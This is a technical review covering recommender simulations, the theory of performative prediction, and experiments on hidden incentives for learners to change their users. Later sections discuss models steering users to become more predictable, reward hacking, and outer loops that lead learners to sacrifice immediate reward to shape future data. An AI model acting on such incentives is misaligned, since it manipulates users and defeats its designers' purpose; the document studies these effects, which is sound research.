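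The choice rule cannot explain the whole decline, because diversity also fell among users at a rate of 1, who never apply it. Some of the decline may come from the measure. The individual Gini coefficient covers only items the user has already taken, and the counts accumulate over time. Suppose a user with fixed habits buys one product 70% of the time and three others 10% of the time each. Her Gini coefficient is always 0 after two purchases and at most 0.17 after three, and it approaches 0.45 in the long run. She therefore appears to become less diverse even though her habits stay the same. The effect would be smaller for the simulated users, who start with six months of real history. Trying something new can also make a user appear less diverse. Someone who has taken two items ten times each has a coefficient of 0, which rises to 0.29 if she tries a third item once.

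Comparing adoption rates is therefore a better way to judge the recommender's effect than following the trend over time, despite the researchers' conclusion. Simulated users who follow recommendations generally end up with more even consumption than those who rely on habit and popularity, but they don't necessarily discover more. Under SpectralCF, the top artists on Last.fm gained almost no new listeners, and the researchers attribute the change to people dividing their attention differently among artists they already played.

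The recommender does seem partly responsible for the concentration of demand on Amazon, because concentration initially grew faster at higher adoption rates. Whether retraining contributed is less clear. In accuracy tests before the simulated period began, SpectralCF recommended only 1.7% of the catalog, or about 25 items. DCN-V2 and BPR, the two other models that concentrated demand most sharply, recommended 4.1% and 7.5%. The remaining five each covered at least 39%. If every purchase came from the same 25 items, the collective Gini coefficient would be at least 0.98, whether or not anyone retrained the model. The simulation has no version with a frozen recommender, which could show whether retraining mattered, and in 2025 Barlacchi and colleagues left the effect of retraining frequency to future work.

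The ranking of the recommenders also changed between the two versions. SpectralCF made customers only moderately more alike in the 2025 version but was among the most homogenizing models in the 2026 version. The researchers had changed the rule for including customers, the amount of past data used in retraining and the models' settings, so it is hard to tell which change affected the ranking.

### What users know and do without the recommender

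In models with an adoption rate, users make a fixed share of their choices outside the recommender. *Simulating the Impact of Recommender Systems* (Hazrati, Elahi and Ricci, 2020) instead varies how many items a user already knows about. Each simulated user has an "awareness set" of popular items and items that suit her. The recommender adds ten items to this set and doubles their value to her, and she then chooses by the softmax rule.

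Suppose every item has a value of 4, but counts as 8 when it is recommended. A user who knows 500 other items follows a recommendation 52% of the time, while one who knows 50,000 does so only 1% of the time. In the simulations, too, the recommender influenced users' choices more when the awareness set was smaller.

More outside activity thus weakens the recommender's effect, but whether that makes consumption more or less diverse depends on what people would choose without the recommender. Almost any recommender narrows the choices of people who would otherwise pick at random. The Princeton simulation is closer to this case, because the items its users find outside the recommender are random new ones. The Amazon and Last.fm simulation is closer to the case where people would otherwise return to old favorites and bestsellers, so a recommender can broaden their choices.

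*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019), by Guy Aridor and colleagues, models users whose consumption can narrow even without a recommender. They are unsure how much they will value each item, and they learn about other items from each one they consume. Because they dislike risk, they have reason to stay close to what they know. The recommender gives them information about the part of an item's value that is common to everyone. Winecoff and colleagues note that recommendations in this model keep individual users from narrowing as they otherwise would, but also make users more like one another. This resembles the diversity paradox, and here the researchers compare the outcome with a population that receives no recommendations.

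### Attention, taste, repeats and new items

When simulated users strongly favor the top of the list, their choices become more alike if everyone gets the same list, but stay different if personalized lists have different items at the top. Suppose two people see the same 20 recommendations, and their choices depend only on how much attention each position gets. If they pay equal attention to every position, they pick the same item 5% of the time. If their attention falls off with rank as in the Princeton simulation, they agree about 9% of the time. If each position gets only a quarter of the attention of the one above it, they agree 60% of the time.

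The effect of drifting tastes is harder to isolate. Tastes move in the DeepMind model and stay fixed in the Princeton one, but this may not explain their different results because, as Winecoff and colleagues point out, the studies also measure different things. Jiang and colleagues measured how far one user's interests moved, while Chaney and colleagues measured how much two users' consumption overlapped. A rule that strengthens tastes with use will tend to narrow each user's interests, but it can make a population either more alike or more divided. To isolate the effect of drift, a study could switch it on and off within one simulation and keep the measure the same. *Algorithmic Drift* (2024) proposes a framework for measuring long-term changes in preferences that also lets users resist suggestions, by choosing from the whole catalog, or follow them out of inertia.

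Whether users can take the same item twice affects both sides of the diversity paradox. If they cannot, every item in a user's history has a count of 1, so the user's Gini coefficient is always 0 and the decline over time on Amazon and Last.fm could not appear. A ban on repeats also limits concentration. In the Princeton simulation, each of 100 users takes 100 different items, so no item can account for more than 1% of all choices. In the Amazon simulation, coffee has no such limit. Allowing repeats therefore makes both narrowing and concentration easier to find. This assumption suits groceries and music better than books, which people usually buy once.

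New items give users alternatives, but they can also make demand look more concentrated. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024) adds items in every round and lets users consume each one only once. If a recommender ranks by popularity, a new item starts at the bottom and may stay there. For example, if a catalog with a collective Gini coefficient of 0.71 grew by half and nobody took any of the new items, the coefficient would rise to 0.81 even though no purchase had changed. A fixed catalog avoids this effect but also prevents new items from displacing old favorites. Hazrati and colleagues found that the entry of new users also had an important effect on collective choices, since a personalized recommender has no history for someone who has just arrived.

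### Checking simulated choices against real ones

Few simulations test their choice rule against what people chose. *Learning Choice Models for Simulating Users' Interactions with Recommender Systems* (Hazrati and Ricci, 2022) does, using logs from an online shop for sports and health products. The logs show the 12 recommendations on each product page and any clicks, including which options a user passed over. The sample has 935 users and 250,000 sets of recommendations, 95% of which received no clicks.

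They fitted two models to these data. The first was the logit model, a standard tool in economics, which here is the softmax rule with clicking nothing as a thirteenth option. The second was a machine-learning model built from many decision trees, which judges each recommendation separately. The machine-learning model predicted individual choices more accurately, but the logit model came closer to the real spread of choices across items, including their Gini coefficient and the share of the catalog that received any clicks.

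These results can both be true. Suppose a shopper picks brand A 60% of the time and brand B 40% of the time. Always predicting A is right 60% of the time but implies that B sells nothing. Randomly predicting A 60% of the time and B otherwise is right only 52% of the time but gives the correct sales for both brands. The less accurate predictor would be the better choice for studying concentration. Hazrati and Ricci took the recommendations from the logs, so a simulated click never changed what the shopper saw next. Their test therefore supports the logit rule but does not test the feedback loop.

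*The Diversity Paradox revisited* also cites a 2020 study by Zeng and colleagues in which predictions of diversity changed when a logit rule was replaced with "bounded rationality", meaning that people don't weigh every option fully. The citation does not specify whether predicted diversity rose or fell. Someone who takes the first acceptable item on a list would behave much like someone whose attention drops steeply down the list, so the effect could depend on whether users all see the same list.

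*From Monolith to Mosaic* (Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera, 2025) included the feedback loop by retraining each recommender every 30 days. It compared 14 choice rules with two years of real activity by 2,461 users of the film site MovieLens. Even under the best combination of rule and recommender, a simulated user picked at least one film that the real person chose in the same period only 4.2% of the time. Genres matched better. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the most successful rule, in which attention falls steeply with rank, scored between 0.864 and 0.873, depending on the recommender.

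It was still the best rule for at most 26% of users. Ungruh and colleagues then gave each user the rule that had fitted them best under one recommender and tested this mixture under the others. The mixture raised the average genre match by 0.002 to 0.005 for the three recommenders that did not choose at random. Part of this small gain is to be expected, because the researchers chose each user's rule using the same two years of behavior that they later tried to match.

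The success of steep attention may also be misleading. As printed, the rule gives the film at rank n a probability of e^(−1.4n), which works out to about one film every three months, while real users chose about two a month. Under ItemKNN, the fewer films a rank-based rule implies, the better its genre match, almost without exception across the ten such rules. A simulated user who rarely chooses anything keeps a history made up mostly of the real person's earlier choices, so her genres will match even if the rule describes her badly. The rule that implies the most choices, about 3.4 a month, had the worst genre match under four of the five recommenders, but it matched the most individual films under every recommender except the random one.

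### Simulations as experiments

Winecoff and colleagues distinguish between simulations that predict what will happen in a particular place and simulations that show what a simple assumption can produce. In the 1950s, American military engineers built a working model of San Francisco Bay to predict the effects of a proposed dam, and they adjusted its pumps until the water behaved as it did in the real bay. The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation shows that a single preference about neighbors is enough to produce segregated neighborhoods. It doesn't resemble any real city, and extra realism would only make that result harder to see.

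Most simulations of recommenders are closer to Schelling's model. Winecoff and colleagues argue that researchers should judge them like laboratory experiments, by whether the design isolates a cause. By this standard, the Amazon and Last.fm study does well to vary the adoption rate, since everything else can stay the same. Its inference from the trend within each run is weaker, because several causes operate there at once.

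*Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) argues that simulated users need not be realistic to be useful. Designers can simulate users with extreme habits and observe how a recommender responds, much as engineers test a bridge with loads it will rarely carry. This can show what a system is capable of, but not how often real users would experience it. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) similarly warns that success in simulation is not "carte blanche" to claim success on a real platform.

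Differences in software and metrics also make results hard to compare across studies. Lucherini and colleagues surveyed 15 simulations of recommenders and other online systems and found that 12 used software written only for that study, with very little consistency in the metrics. Winecoff and colleagues recommend that researchers report a few shared measures alongside any new ones. Shared measures would still need to be used carefully, as the individual Gini coefficient shows.

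### Language-model users and calibration

Some recent simulations replace the choice formula with a language model that predicts what a user would pick from a description of that user. Barlacchi and colleagues cite Cai and colleagues (2025), who use language-model agents, as an example of simulation without periodic retraining. Such a simulation cannot show the effects of retraining, however realistic its users are.

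A language model simulating a user can give a plausible reason for every click, but its clicks may still differ from those of real people. Like a formula, it should have to predict choices it has not seen and reproduce how choices spread across items as its own decisions accumulate over months. Public datasets such as MovieLens make a fair test harder because the model's training data may include the ratings or much writing about the films.

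The researchers in the Amazon study could check their choice rule against data they already have. They took the number and timing of purchases from real records, so they also have the items customers bought during the simulated period. They could compare the real and simulated individual Gini coefficients month by month, but they report no such comparison. A close match would make the choice rule more believable, but it would not isolate the recommender's influence, because Amazon was recommending products to these customers throughout. Estimating that influence would require data on what each customer saw and passed over, and ideally some recommendations varied at random.

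## When repeated retraining settles down: the theory of performative stability

Every simulation described so far needed a rule for how users choose, and much of the result depended on that rule. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) left open why people respond to a model and assumed only that the data depend on which model is deployed. They asked when repeated retraining would stop changing the model. A prediction is "performative" if it influences the outcome it predicts, and one of their examples is that recommendations shape preferences and thus consumption.

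### The map from a model to its data

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The *distribution map* D assigns to each θ the distribution of data, such as users' features and clicks, that the company would observe after deploying that model. Ordinary machine learning treats D as constant. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss, or error, of model θ on data point z, then retraining on the latest data gives

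θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θₜ).

Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimization. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. Its *performative risk* is its average loss on those data,

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θ),

and a *performatively optimal* model is one with the lowest performative risk. In this formula θ appears twice, once in the loss and once in the data. Retraining holds the data fixed while it looks for a model with a lower loss. Finding an optimal model also means taking into account how each candidate would change the data.

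The map does not specify a mechanism. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes a platform that predicts a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. The same map could also describe a change in taste or in who uses the service. It can even include the responses of people who make the content. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a model that learns that celebrities in video thumbnails attract clicks. Makers of poor videos then start using such thumbnails, and the link between celebrity thumbnails and clicks weakens.

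### The coin example, read as clicks

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the theory with a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Read as clicks, the example has two groups of users, fans of a topic (X = +1) and everyone else (X = −1). Suppose the groups are equally large. The model predicts that a user will click with probability

½ + θX,

but the true probability is

½ + μX + εθX.

Here μ is how far each group's taste is from a 50% chance of clicking, and ε is how strongly the prediction influences the click. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, if the model predicts 50% for everyone, fans click 70% of the time and others 30%.

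The model that best fits the data from model θ predicts the observed click rate, μ + εθ. Starting from θ = 0, repeated retraining gives 0.20, 0.25, 0.2625 and so on, approaching μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.267. The last column of the table gives the performative risk, with squared error as the loss.

| Deployed model | Predicted clicks, fans | Actual clicks, fans | Actual clicks, others | Average loss |
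|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 50% | 70% | 30% | 0.250 |
| θ = 0.20 | 70% | 75% | 25% | 0.190 |
| θ = 0.25 | 75% | 76.3% | 23.8% | 0.181 |
| θ ≈ 0.267 (stable) | 76.7% | 76.7% | 23.3% | 0.179 |
| θ = 0.40 (optimal) | 90% | 80% | 20% | 0.170 |

By the end of retraining, fans click more than they did at first and others click less. Three-quarters of the change comes from deploying the first fitted model, θ = 0.20, and would have happened even if the company had never retrained again.

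The optimal model, at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), moves users about half as far again. It does so by exaggerating: it predicts that fans will click 90% of the time, when in fact they click 80% of the time. If p is the true click probability, the average squared error is

p(1 − p) + (p − prediction)².

The first term is largest when p is ½ and falls as users become more predictable. At the optimum, the exaggeration raises the second term by 0.01 but lowers the first from 0.179 to 0.160. An optimizer that accounts for its own influence therefore makes somewhat less accurate predictions to make users easier to predict.

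This resembles Russell's claim about click maximizers, except that the gain is in accuracy. Average clicks stay at 50% throughout because extra clicks from fans are offset by fewer clicks from others, so a company paid per click would gain nothing by moving from the stable model to the optimal one.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide a move from the stable model to the optimal one into *learning*, which is fitting current data better, and *steering*, which is changing the data to make them easier to fit. On data from the stable model, the optimal model has a loss of 0.197, compared with 0.179 for the stable model. Deploying the optimal model changes the data and lowers its loss to 0.170. An engineer who compared the two on logged data would reject the optimal model, so ordinary retraining stays at the stable one.

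### Why weak influence makes retraining converge

The main theorem has three conditions:

- The loss is γ-strongly convex: as a function of θ, it curves upward everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative γ.
- The loss is β-smooth: if a data point moves by some distance, the slope of the loss in θ changes by at most β times that distance. (The original version puts the same limit on changes in θ.)
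- The map is ε-sensitive: if θ moves by some distance, the data distribution moves at most ε times as far. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least total movement of probability that turns one distribution into another.

If εβ/γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point. After k rounds, the remaining distance is at most

(εβ/γ)^k × the starting distance.

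The proof compares two models whose parameters are a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so at any given θ the slopes of their average losses differ by at most βεd. At the best fit for the second model's data, the slope on those data is zero, so the slope on the first model's data is at most βεd. Because the loss curves by at least γ, the slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the best fit. The two best fits are therefore at most βεd/γ apart. Retraining turns a gap of d into a gap of at most (εβ/γ)d, so it is a contraction, a rule that always shrinks gaps by a fixed factor, when εβ/γ is below 1.

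In the coin example, β and γ are both 2, so the factor is 0.25. Each retraining removes three-quarters of the remaining distance to 0.267.

Retraining may not converge if any one of the conditions fails. For example, take the loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and suppose that deploying θ makes the outcome y equal to εθ. For a fixed y, the loss is a straight line in θ, with no curvature. Retraining after any positive θ gives −1, and retraining after −1 gives 1, so the model alternates between the two forever, however small ε is.

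The convexity condition is a problem for real recommenders. Large platforms rank items with neural networks, whose losses are generally not convex in their parameters. Even for simple linear models, the usual losses need an added penalty on large parameters to be strongly convex at every data point. The theorem is therefore better evidence that retraining can settle than that it does settle in any particular feed.

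### When no stable model exists, or none is easy to find

Suppose the model predicts one number between 0 and 1, the share of users who will click a certain post. If it predicts half or more, the platform shows the post so often that people tire of it and nobody clicks. If it predicts less than half, the platform shows the post sparingly and everyone who sees it clicks. A prediction of 1 produces no clicks, so retraining gives 0. A prediction of 0 then produces clicks from everyone, so retraining gives 1. The model alternates between 0 and 1, and no stable model exists. (The story about the post is an illustration, but the numbers are an example from Perdomo and colleagues.)

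The jump at one half causes the trouble. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount how the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954 that a public forecast can come true despite its own influence if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. A continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right must meet the diagonal where the outcome equals the forecast. In the post example, the curve jumps over the diagonal without touching it.

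A greedy recommender has such jumps because a tiny change in its estimates can reverse the order of two items. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of public schools in Wisconsin, where students got extra help if a model's prediction for them fell below a cutoff, and chances of graduating jumped at that cutoff. In a large and varied population, though, a small change in the model affects only the few people near a cutoff, so the data as a whole may still change smoothly.

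Smoothness guarantees that a stable model exists under fairly mild conditions, but doesn't make it easy to find. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that finding one is PPAD-hard once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be very hard to find. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game where no player gains by changing only their own strategy. "PPAD-hard" means that a fast method for finding stable models would also give a fast method for every problem in the class, which most researchers consider unlikely.

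Finding a stable model remains hard even for a squared loss and a response that is linear apart from a constant. With the loss ½(θ − z)², summed over the parameters, and data z = g(θ), retraining replaces θ with g(θ). A stable model is then a point that g leaves unchanged, and a suitable choice of g can encode other hard problems of finding such a point. When εβ/γ is very close to 1, only very precise solutions are hard to find, but rough ones also become hard to find once the ratio exceeds 1 by some fixed amount. This is a worst-case result about models with many parameters, so it doesn't show that retraining on any actual platform fails to settle.

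An engineer could try to force the ratio below 1 by penalizing large parameters, which increases γ. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a strong penalty may eliminate the meaningful stable models. The effect is milder in the coin example, where adding θ² to the loss halves each retrained value and the process settles at about 0.114. The penalty reduces the model's influence by making its predictions worse. Fans then click 73% of the time instead of 77%, but the model predicts only 61%.

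### Randomizing over old models

Farina and Perdomo get around both the lack of stable models and the hardness result by letting the company use a mixture of models, drawing one at random for each prediction. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

Their method relies on no-regret algorithms. After T rounds, an algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss that the best single model, chosen in hindsight, would have had on the same data. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its average regret per round shrinks toward zero whatever data it encounters, including data that react to its choices. Suppose a company runs such an algorithm for T rounds, keeps all T models and then picks among them with equal probability. Farina and Perdomo prove that, in expectation, no single model could improve on this mixture by more than

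regret / T.

The result holds for any response map, even one with jumps. On average, the mixture produces the same data as the T models did in turn, and regret already measures those models against every alternative on those data. Sampling noise cancels out on average.

Not every mixture is stable. In the example with the post, an equal mixture of the models 0 and 1 has an average loss of 1, because every prediction is completely wrong. A constant prediction of ½ would have a loss of only ¼ on the same data. Retraining on all past data, rather than on the latest round, avoids this problem. If the first prediction is 1, the later ones are 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on. These predictions approach ½, and the mixture of them becomes stable.

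The predictions in this example hardly change any more, but the users' behavior never settles. Whenever the model predicts ½, nobody clicks, and in the next round it predicts slightly less, so everyone clicks.

For strongly convex losses, the regret from retraining on all past data grows logarithmically with T, so the possible improvement shrinks almost as fast as 1/T. Gradient descent, the step-by-step method in the Facebook model, is also no-regret if the loss is convex, so companies that update their models incrementally are close to using a method the theorem covers. However, they usually deploy the newest model, while the guarantee applies to a model chosen at random from all those so far.

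A second paper, Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, considers how many models a company has to try on its users. The authors regard this as the main cost, since a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. For convex losses, their algorithm needs roughly

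d × log(1/tolerance)

deployments, where d is the number of parameters and the tolerance is how far from stable the mixture may be. This is a large saving when d is small and the tolerance is tight. For a model with a million parameters, the formula still implies millions of deployments.

The same paper shows that if the loss meets the earlier conditions and εβ/γ is at most 1, the company can average the parameters of all the models in the mixture to get a single stable model. This requires a slightly stricter definition of a stable mixture, which the paper's algorithm satisfies. The authors call the assumption that predictions have only a weak and smooth influence "patently false in practice", so they see this result as a special case.

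### Users who change gradually

In the original framework, the data depend only on the model currently in use. If the company in the coin example went back to θ = 0, fans would immediately return to clicking 70% of the time. This is plausible if the model affects clicks by moving a post up the page, but not if it has changed someone's taste.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the model. In one of their examples, a fraction δ of the data responds to the current model and the rest stays as it was:

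new data = (1 − δ) × previous data + δ × D(θ).

In the coin example with δ = 0.1, fans start out clicking 70% of the time and the model predicts this correctly. Retraining ends at the same stable model as before, but each round closes only 7.5% of the remaining gap. After one round, fans click 70.5% of the time, compared with 76.7% eventually, so a short experiment would miss nearly all of the effect.

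Dependence on the past can also prevent retraining from settling. In another example from Brown and colleagues, the outcome is

1 + ε × previous outcome + ε × prediction.

Suppose the outcome is the number of hours a user watches each week, and ε is 0.6. If only the prediction mattered, retraining would settle at 2.5 hours. When the previous outcome matters too, each retraining changes the prediction by 1.2 times as much as the last one did, and viewing grows without limit. If the company froze the model at a prediction of 1 hour, viewing would level off at 4 hours. Unlike in the coin example, retraining causes most of the change here.

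Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1, where ε now limits the influence of both the model and the previous data. This condition is stricter than the original, and stricter than some cases require, since retraining still converges for the slowly changing fans even though the condition fails there. They note that a company has no clear way to verify how its users respond, so they advise reading their results as conditional statements. Their experiments, like those of Perdomo and colleagues, simulate loan applicants reacting to a credit score and don't test how people respond to recommendations.

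In this setting, a model is stable when the population has stopped changing under it and it is the best fit to that population. Brown and colleagues define an optimal model as the one that would have the lowest loss in the long run if the company never replaced it. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that specialized algorithms can solve such problems more efficiently than general reinforcement learning, because the company observes the whole current data distribution and not just a reward.

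Farina and Perdomo also extend their first result to data that depend on the entire history of deployed models, and give music recommendation as an example. They prove that a no-regret algorithm produces a "stable sequence", meaning that in the long run no fixed model would have done better on average on the same data. Because they assume nothing about how the models affect the data, this doesn't guarantee that users or models settle. The models recommending to a user whose interests grow forever, like the one in the DeepMind model, could still form a stable sequence.

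### Stable at a bad outcome

When influence is strong, there may be several stable models, and some may be very poor. Suppose a model predicts a single click probability p for everyone, and the true probability is

½ + 2(p − ½),

cut off at 0 and 1. Influence here is twice the level at which the convergence theorem stops applying. There are three stable models. If the model predicts 0, nobody clicks; if it predicts 1, everyone clicks; and if it predicts ½, half of them do. All three predictions are exactly right.

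The model that predicts ½ nevertheless has the highest performative risk of any model in this example. Its average loss is 0.25, which is no better than guessing, while the other two stable models have a loss of zero. Retraining would not bring the company to ½ unless it started there. A first prediction of 0.51 leads to 0.52, 0.54, 0.58, 0.66, 0.82 and then 1. A first prediction of 0.49 eventually leads to 0, so two companies with almost identical first models would end up with opposite users.

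Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves a much more general version of this point. He considers predictors that are calibrated within every subgroup one might examine, so that, for example, 70% of the cases given a 70% chance in each subgroup turn out positive. For yes-or-no outcomes, such predictors are always performatively stable under squared loss, but in some cases one of them explains none of the variation in outcomes and has the highest possible performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues showed that when influence is weak, every stable model lies close to every optimal one under strong convexity, which rules out the worst of these cases.

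A company can check whether its model is stable by retraining on current data and seeing whether the new model beats the one in use. Those data usually can't show how a different model would perform after deployment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call echo chambers "an apt metaphor for stable points", since current data give no reason to change a stable model, just as what people hear in an echo chamber doesn't challenge their beliefs.

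The problem can arise even when a system's objective matches what its users want. *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics* (Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, ICML 2026) studies AI systems that learn from their interactions with users. The users adapt strategically, their prompts only partly reveal what they want, and the company retrains greedily, without exploring alternatives. In every version of the model, the process has some chance of settling at an outcome worse than the best equilibrium. In some versions, which aren't just isolated special cases, it ends up strictly worse than where it began. The chance of the first failure could be very small, and the model concerns prompting rather than feeds. But too little exploration causes that failure, and it also let luck decide which items became popular in Burghardt and Lerman's simulation.

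### Accuracy as the goal

As with the bandit that Lankireddy and colleagues studied, accurate predictions don't show that users stayed the same. By the time retraining settles in the coin example, the fans' click rate has moved by almost seven percentage points. We also can't tell from the theory whether their tastes changed, because the map records only the resulting data. Other models of users, such as Facebook's model of preference amplification, need not settle at all.

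These definitions also don't measure whether users are better off. Gilbert and colleagues object that success in this framework "amounts to ensuring that the population is highly predictable". They warn that wherever other goals conflict with predictability, there is a risk of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective while defeating its purpose. The objection applies most directly to performative optimality. In the example with three stable models, users who click everything and users who ignore everything count as equally good. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that designers change the loss to reflect their other goals and document their reasons.

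The framework also allows other losses, and Perdomo mentions one that rewards a desired outcome, such as −y, where y is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. On a fixed set of data, this loss is the same for every model, so every model is stable and retraining gives no basis for choosing among them. Any gain in clicks has to come from steering. A company that doesn't already know how users respond would have to deploy different models and compare the results to find that gain.

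## Experiments on hidden incentives to change users

Krueger and colleagues warned that selecting myopic learners by their results can bring back an incentive to influence users. To test this, they built three small artificial environments. Two are "unit tests", a software term for quick checks of a single property, and the third is a toy news site. An earlier version of the work, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, 2019), appeared at a workshop on machine-learning safety.

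### Present, revealed and pursued

An incentive for some behavior is *present* if the behavior would improve the learner's score. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would behave that way more often than chance; otherwise it is *hidden* from that learner. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

Suppose some types of user are easier to predict than others. A recommender would become more accurate if the unpredictable users left, so there is an incentive to drive them away. This incentive is hidden from a myopic recommender, but a process that selects recommenders by their later accuracy could reveal it. Even then, the recommender might not act on it, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which articles drive people away, or because other ways of gaining accuracy work better.

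Machine learning developers routinely hide incentives from models as a precaution. For example, any model would score better on its final test if it memorized the answers, so developers keep the test data out of training.

It is hard to tell from behavior alone whether an incentive is hidden. A recommender may drive nobody away because it is too small to have learned how, or it may drive people away by accident. Krueger and colleagues therefore made the unit tests so simple that they could expect a learner to pursue any incentive its training revealed.

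### Copying the winners

The main outer loop in the experiments is population-based training, a method that Jaderberg and colleagues published in 2017. It trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, it does three things:

1. It scores every learner.
2. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%.
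3. It randomly perturbs the learners' settings, such as the learning rate.

Engineers use the method to find good settings without running many separate experiments. But the second step copies what a learner has learned as well as its settings. If a learner happens to do something that improves its later results, the outer loop can spread that behavior through the population, even though no learner's own training would have produced it.

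In both unit tests, the outer loop scored each learner only on the last step of the interval. A learner's result on that step depends partly on what it did on the step before, so this scoring is less myopic than the learners' own training, even though it covers only one step.

### A wrong guess that pays off later

In the prediction test, the learner has no inputs and guesses two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, at every step. Both average zero, and the loss is the squared error, so the best guess for each is 0. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is σ², unless the learner's guess for y₂ on the previous step was above 0.5, in which case y₁ is exactly 0.

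For a random number that averages zero, the expected squared error is its variance plus the square of the guess. If σ² is 1, a learner that always guesses 0 for both numbers has an expected loss of

1 + 1 = 2 per step.

A learner that always guesses 0 for y₁ and just over 0.5 for y₂ soon has an expected loss of about

0 + (1 + 0.25) = 1.25 per step.

The wrong guess costs 0.25 now and saves σ² on the next step, so it pays whenever σ² is above 0.25.

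Krueger and colleagues trained the learner by gradient descent, which pulls the guess for y₂ back toward 0 because the reduction in loss from a higher guess comes one step too late to affect the gradient. The guess can still rise above 0.5 by chance because the training targets are noisy. If the outer loop scores the learner on the following step, the lower loss makes the learner more likely to be copied.

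### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In the other unit test, the learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on its own previous choice:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Whatever the learner did last time, defecting now pays ½ more than cooperating. But it also lowers the next reward by 1. A learner that always defects gets −½ per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. One that cooperates at random with probability p averages

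(p − 1)/2,

so more cooperation is always better in the long run. A learner that planned ahead would cooperate if its discount factor were above ½, since it would give up ½ now for 1 on the next step.

Here the researchers want the learner to defect. They set the discount factor to 0, so cooperation would mean that a later reward had still shaped its behavior. The equivalent for a recommender would be accepting fewer clicks today to have a user who clicks more tomorrow.

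The learner's policy is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. The learner trains with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely if a high reward follows it. A learner fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

The learners almost never failed either test without an outer loop, but they often failed with population-based training, especially when the population was large and the interval was short. The populations in the prisoner's dilemma had 10, 100 or 1,000 learners. A large population is more likely to include a learner that happens to cooperate a lot, and frequent copying can spread that learner's behavior before its own training pulls it back toward defection.

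The failures occurred even when the interval was a single step, so that the outer loop's horizon was no longer than the learners'. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between steps, since a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step and is now getting the reward for that.

The paper illustrates this with five learners that all cooperate and get 0. One of them, A, switches to defecting and gets ½, so the outer loop replaces another learner, B, with a copy of A. On the next step, B defects for the first time and gets ½, while A defects again and gets −½ because of its earlier defection. The outer loop then replaces A with a copy of B, and the paper says the cycle repeats. Under the rules as described, however, A and B both get −½ on the following step while the three cooperators still get 0, so the outer loop starts replacing defectors with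 cooperators, and everyone cooperates again within a few steps.

In the opposite case, a lone cooperator among defectors would get −1 on its first step, the lowest reward in the table. With an interval of one, copying would then remove it immediately, so cooperation can survive more easily than it can begin. In the experiment, the learners' initial probabilities of defecting averaged one half, so some cooperation was present from the start.

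As a check, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that adjusted the learners' parameters to raise total reward over the interval. With this loop, the learners cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step. An outer loop can thus reveal the incentive either by counting rewards over a longer period or by picking up the correlation between a learner's present and past behavior.

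Both of these outer loops act directly on what the learners have learned. Engineers often tune only settings such as the learning rate, which gives the outer loop much less control. The paper does not test an outer loop limited in this way. However, an A/B test, in which a company tries versions of its system on live users and keeps the better one, does select whole models.

### Cooperation without an outer loop

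Krueger and colleagues also found a learner that could fail the prisoner's dilemma on its own. It used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate, Q, of each action's value. The learner picked the action with the higher estimate in 90% of steps and picked at random in the other 10%. With a discount factor of 0, Q is the average reward received immediately after taking that action. In three of the five runs shown in the main text, the learner cooperated about 80–90% of the time. It failed in ten of a larger set of 30 runs, which includes those five. Some failures persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

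The learner has no record of its previous action, so it cannot determine which row of the reward table applies. It compares the average reward from cooperating with the average reward from defecting, but these averages cover different situations. Because it usually repeats its previous action, most of its cooperative moves follow cooperation, and many of its defections follow defection.

In the failed runs, both averages stayed around −0.07. We can work out from the reward table how often each action must have followed cooperation:

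| Action | Share that followed cooperation | Average reward | Average reward if the share were 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 93% | −0.07 | −0.50 |
| Defect | 43% | −0.07 | 0 |

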